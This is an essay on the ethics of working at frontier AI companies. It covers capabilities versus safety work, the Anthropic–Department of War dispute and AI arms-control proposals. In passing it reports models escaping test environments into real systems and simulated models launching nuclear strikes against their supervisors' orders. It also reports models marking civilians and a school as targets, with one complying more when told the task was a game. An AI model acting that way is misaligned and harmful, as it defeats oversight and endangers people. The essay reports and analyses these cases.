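Another respondent objected most to publishing advances, releasing models openly and making AI look profitable, because these draw more people into the race. This person would still accept AI jobs at companies that keep their research secret and don't advance the state of the art.

Other respondents were much more relaxed. One thought that the value of what a junior engineer learns outweighs the danger they add, but that raising money or generating excitement for a company is probably bad. Another would allow capabilities work at a large company if it improved trust between the leading developers. This respondent said that making one company 1 per cent less worried that another will betray it would be a significant contribution, but that 0.1 per cent might be too little. An employee probably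 couldn't measure such a change, and the respondent advised people who can't judge such things to avoid capabilities research altogether.

In the best-known reply, the respondent argued that one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The respondent thought the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field were likely to be much larger than that.

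A small fraction of the field can do a lot of harm if the stakes are as high as the respondents feared. If 6,000 people together bring powerful AI a year closer, each brings it about an hour and a half closer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Then each researcher's hour and a half adds about 13,000 expected deaths.

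But the same multiplication applies to the benefits. If 600 safety researchers do all the useful preparation in that year, one more of them does ten times as much good as one capabilities researcher does harm. Someone who spends a year learning the trade on capabilities work would then offset the harm with about five extra weeks of safety work later. If only 1,000 people advance the frontier, which may be closer to the truth than counting everybody at a conference, offsetting the harm takes about seven months. The respondent's conclusion therefore holds on these invented figures, but only for people who actually move to safety work and would otherwise have done less of it.

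Many people who take jobs at AI companies may not leave them. Two respondents who thought such jobs could be worthwhile warned that people in them can become less worried about AI because of the people around them rather than because of good arguments. One suggested also spending some time working outside these companies, and the other advised socializing with people who worry about AI. 80,000 Hours likewise recommends having friends outside the company, and adds that pay is often high enough to make leaving difficult. It is wary of the 1/6,000 argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, though it doesn't claim the argument is always wrong.

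### Whether safety staff do harm too

Some critics think that even safety research at these companies does net harm. They argue that a respected safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it avoid stricter laws and recruit idealistic engineers. One critic spent months asking 80,000 Hours to change its job board, which described its listings as handpicked for tackling the world's most pressing problems. The listings included IT support and product jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and carried no warning about either employer. The charity removed one advertisement and otherwise changed little.

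In its reply, 80,000 Hours disagreed that technical safety research at these companies is net harmful. It also said that a job there can be the best step for some readers even if it is unrelated to safety. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, which is in some tension with the charity's own rule about acceleration.

Good safety research could plausibly do harm. One of the survey's respondents pointed out that a real improvement in safety can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Accurate missiles raise the same problem when they lead a government to order more strikes. A technique that halves the risk from each release, for example, does harm only if the company responds by making more than twice as many risky releases.

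So the critics' claim depends on whether companies would hold models back without the safety work. OpenAI's initial limits on its Astra model suggest that they sometimes would. But competition pushes them to release anyway, and when they do, the safety work reduces the danger. The claim is also implausible for some kinds of work, such as guarding the weights against thieves, which does little to speed up the next model and is useful however irresponsible the company is.

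### Joining a company that may do net harm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and other AI companies are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He explains why he joined one anyway in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

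Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do things such as share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation. He likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that this comparison can mislead, since the company's employees would all be doing something else. He also argues that his decision depends on whether his own work there would be good, not on his view of the company's overall effect.

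His reasoning can be written as a short formula. An employee makes the company slightly better at whatever it does, and also has particular effects of their own:

**Employee's effect = mV + w**

V is the company's net effect on the world, m is the fraction by which the employee makes the company more effective, and w is the effect of the employee's particular work. Suppose a company raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and an employee makes it one ten-thousandth more effective. Strengthening the company then adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, so the job does net good if the employee's own work lowers that chance by more than one in a million.

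Carlsmith is right that a job can do good even if the employer is net negative. But under the formula, an account manager who sells subscriptions can't use his argument, because that job has almost nothing to count as w. Whether it does good depends almost entirely on V. Most jobs at a frontier company are more like the account manager's than Carlsmith's.

He recognises that the job could still be wrong in itself even if its benefits outweigh its harms. He also considers a decision-theoretic objection that people who reason alike should choose the policy they would want all of them to follow, which might be to stay out of the race. He thinks this objection fails for companies because some developers intend to charge ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic's restraint would not influence them. On the moral question, he mostly relies on an intuition that safety researchers he knows at such companies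 are right to be there. That is honest, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

One reader commented that the essay looks like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and would rather Carlsmith had campaigned for an international treaty. This is a fair challenge to his choice of job, because he has to compare the job with his best alternative. Carlsmith supports restraining AI development, and thinks an AI company can promote restraint by setting good standards and publishing evidence of danger. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would cost it a lot of money. He says he would leave if he came to think joining was a mistake.

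### Resigning, and signing a letter

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports his complaint that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Earlier that summer, both companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, and both had paused some tests while they added safeguards.

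Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project under orders not to discuss his reasons, whereas Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Glover's spiral, in which one refusal makes others more likely, can begin under these conditions, but it is unclear whether it did. Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and the two employees have stayed in their jobs, so they haven't refused anything. Coxon's case does show that three years inside these companies doesn't always make people less worried.

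Other employees stayed in the industry and tried to change it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

The letter addresses a weakness of individual refusal. An engineer or company that slows down alone may only help a competitor, whereas tools that work internationally could slow everybody at once. A warning from more than a thousand insiders is also harder to dismiss than one from a single former employee. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it doesn't change the signatories' daily work. Someone who builds automated researchers while asking for limits on them still adds to the pace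 of development until those limits exist.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Both companies also have a military customer. By early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

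In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on the 26th.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He said that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that existing law gave too little protection. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable to control them, though he said such weapons might one day prove critical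 to national defence. He had offered to help the department with research to make the systems more reliable.

Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, so he wasn't objecting to weapons research as Forge or Rotblat did. An applicant who opposes all weapons work has reason to avoid Anthropic too, despite what the company refused in February.

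The department's supporters answer that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether its product will work. This is a serious argument, particularly if the model might refuse during an operation. But it doesn't show that anyone must supply a product for every lawful purpose, and laws can lag far behind the technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks Congress should have set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, in which case Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military.

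### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI said these protections went further than those in any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

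The contract still lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". The published clause on weapons is also narrower than the red line. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it doesn't apply where none of those requires it. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not in the clause about human control.

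OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls, and its security-cleared engineers help the department use them. The company argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud-only restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but much less of one for a system that picks targets at a headquarters and sends the coordinates to a weapon.

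On 2 March, after further talks, OpenAI and the department added a term barring the department from deliberately tracking Americans, even with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Amodei had complained about bought data four days earlier. This suggests that his refusal, or the public argument that followed, may have improved OpenAI's terms, although OpenAI credits its discussions with the department.

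In that case, Anthropic's refusal had some effect even though another company was willing to do the work. People who make the usual excuse that someone else will do it overlook the possibility that the replacement will get better conditions because the first choice refused.

### Two designations in two courts

In response to the refusal, Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that he would have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had heard nothing directly from the department or the White House about the state of the negotiations. Formal notice came on 4 March. The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts and told contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor, and two days later it ordered its staff to remove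 Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She found that the department had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company and had violated its freedom of speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

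The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department would need new versions.

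The department also had some evidence that a refusal could happen. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

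Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate sabotage rather than at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling weakens the argument that a careful supplier can restrain military use of its technology, because its bargaining power depends on being able to refuse the military's demands.

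On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

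Even after Anthropic refused and the talks collapsed, the military used Claude to support American operations against Iran. By September the department expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It was also beginning to use leading models specially tuned for military work. Anthropic had told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

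Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The OpenAI employees were helping a competitor resist terms of the kind their own employer had just accepted. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation.

### The demand to delist OpenAI

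The day after OpenAI made its agreement, Nick called on 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job from its board and to amend any article that recommended working there. A commenter supported this call by quoting the charity's 2015 passage on weapons research. Another commenter said there might once have been decent arguments for working at OpenAI, but doing so was now close to indefensible.

A third commenter, Dicentra, replied that OpenAI might create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, so it was important that it had a good safety team. Dicentra said the case for working there had never depended on trusting the company. The critics answered that if this was the argument, 80,000 Hours should say so openly and warn applicants that OpenAI had proved untrustworthy. One of them doubted that most machine-learning engineers had the social skills and moral stamina to resist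 an employer they disagreed with.

The 2024 review already makes a version of Dicentra's argument. It says that people can reduce risk from within a company that is making things more dangerous overall, describes OpenAI's failings, and advises employees to be ready to quit. But someone who goes straight from a job advertisement to the application form may never see the review. A short warning on each OpenAI listing would have addressed much of the complaint.

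The 2015 passage is a weak reason for removing every OpenAI job, because it concerns people who develop new ways of waging war, and someone who tests ChatGPT for dangerous behaviour isn't doing that. Removing them all also conflicts with the charity's own rule, which is to judge the role rather than the employer. One commenter said that OpenAI had signed up to operate mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract forbids these in at least some circumstances. The passage is relevant, though, to the security-cleared engineers whom OpenAI sends to help the department, because some of them may well be working on the systems that armed forces need in order to use their weapons.

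A better argument for delisting is that a charity's advertisement is also an endorsement. If 80,000 Hours stopped advertising a company's jobs and said why, it might influence other applicants and the company itself. However, fewer safety-minded candidates would apply for the posts that most need them. Removing sales and general engineering jobs while keeping the safety ones would largely avoid that problem.

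### Whether a general model is weapons research

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, complained on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department clearly wants a general model partly for weapons work, but that doesn't make everyone who builds the model a weapons researcher.

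A researcher who makes a model better at programming isn't trying to improve weapons, even if an arms manufacturer later uses the model to write missile software. Forge makes the same point about steelmakers. This reasoning doesn't cover teams that adapt a model for a military purpose. Engineers who tune a model to recommend targets are doing weapons research by any reasonable definition, and those who tune one to schedule maintenance for military aircraft are at least close to it.

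Government lawyers have made a similar distinction between selling a tool and joining a project. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under an ordinary licence, as a tool to write software for a military system. They were describing a legal rule about subcontractors, not a moral one.

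But a general model can have military abilities that nobody intended to give it. In November 2026 the American evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading models computer-generated drone views of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of its responses. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 per cent, but that rose to 82 per cent when the researchers told it the exercise was a video game.

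Among other mistakes, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, 14 civilians. The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where American missiles reportedly hit a school beside a military compound in February and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it.

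The headline percentages measure how often the models complied, not how accurate they were, and drawing boxes on a picture is very different from firing a missile. But the results support Amodei's claim that these systems are too unreliable to choose targets alone. Anthropic had banned customers in October from using Claude to build targeting software, yet no automatic filter blocked any request in the test. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

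Someone who works on those safeguards is doing about as much as an employee can to keep a general model out of weapons. The safeguards can't do this perfectly, because the ability to recognise vehicles and buildings is also useful for disaster relief and map-making. They also may not bind the military, which wants models without such restrictions and has found companies to supply models on its terms.

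In July OpenAI published national security principles that repeat its three red lines and support legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislation would bind every supplier, not just the one whose contract contains a red line.

### AI researchers as arms controllers

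Even with national laws, each country would still worry about the others. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose that AI researchers take a leading role in developing international limits. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre. They cite the Pugwash conferences, in which Rotblat was prominent, as an example of what scientists can do.

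They think diplomats can't manage this without technical help, because arms control depends on being able to check that the other side is complying. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to prove to a suspicious rival what it will do in a crisis.

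Fujimoto and Benz fear that a model could start or worsen a war against its owners' wishes. In one set of simulations, five models playing national leaders all showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended in violent or nuclear attacks. In another, some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. A model may behave differently when playing a leader in a story than in real use. But two countries could hardly rely on a treaty if each had handed decisions to a system that might ignore both countries' wishes.

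For that reason they suggest that each country should want its enemies to keep people in charge. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the warning and declared a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. A faster automatic system that followed procedure might have reported an attack to the leadership.

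Their proposals include tools for inspecting military models without revealing secrets, research on cooperation between adversaries, and ways to detect when people are gradually losing control. They also suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI, which inspectors might be able to monitor. The limit would apply only to military systems, to avoid holding back civilian ones.

That last restriction looks like a mistake. The models in the Vals test were general products that could pick out targets even though no military programme had trained them. A country could obey a limit on military computing and then adapt a commercial model, or download an open-weight one, in a fraction of the time it takes to train a new one. A useful limit would have to cover how countries adapt and use general models, which is much harder to see from outside than a missile or a data centre.

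Fujimoto and Benz take other objections seriously. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, largely because so many laboratories do research with both peaceful and military uses, and Fujimoto and Benz expect verification to be even harder for AI. The political conditions are also poor, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. Countries could start more modestly by telling one another more about their military AI, without agreeing to any limits.

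Verifying compliance with AI treaties suits people who are deciding whether to join an AI company, because it needs many of the same skills as safety research there. Treaty inspectors and safety teams both want to know what a model will do before anyone relies on it. Government institutes and non-profits such as METR already employ people to test models for dangerous abilities. Someone who develops a reliable way to verify a model's behaviour could help both inspectors and companies without adding much to the AI race.
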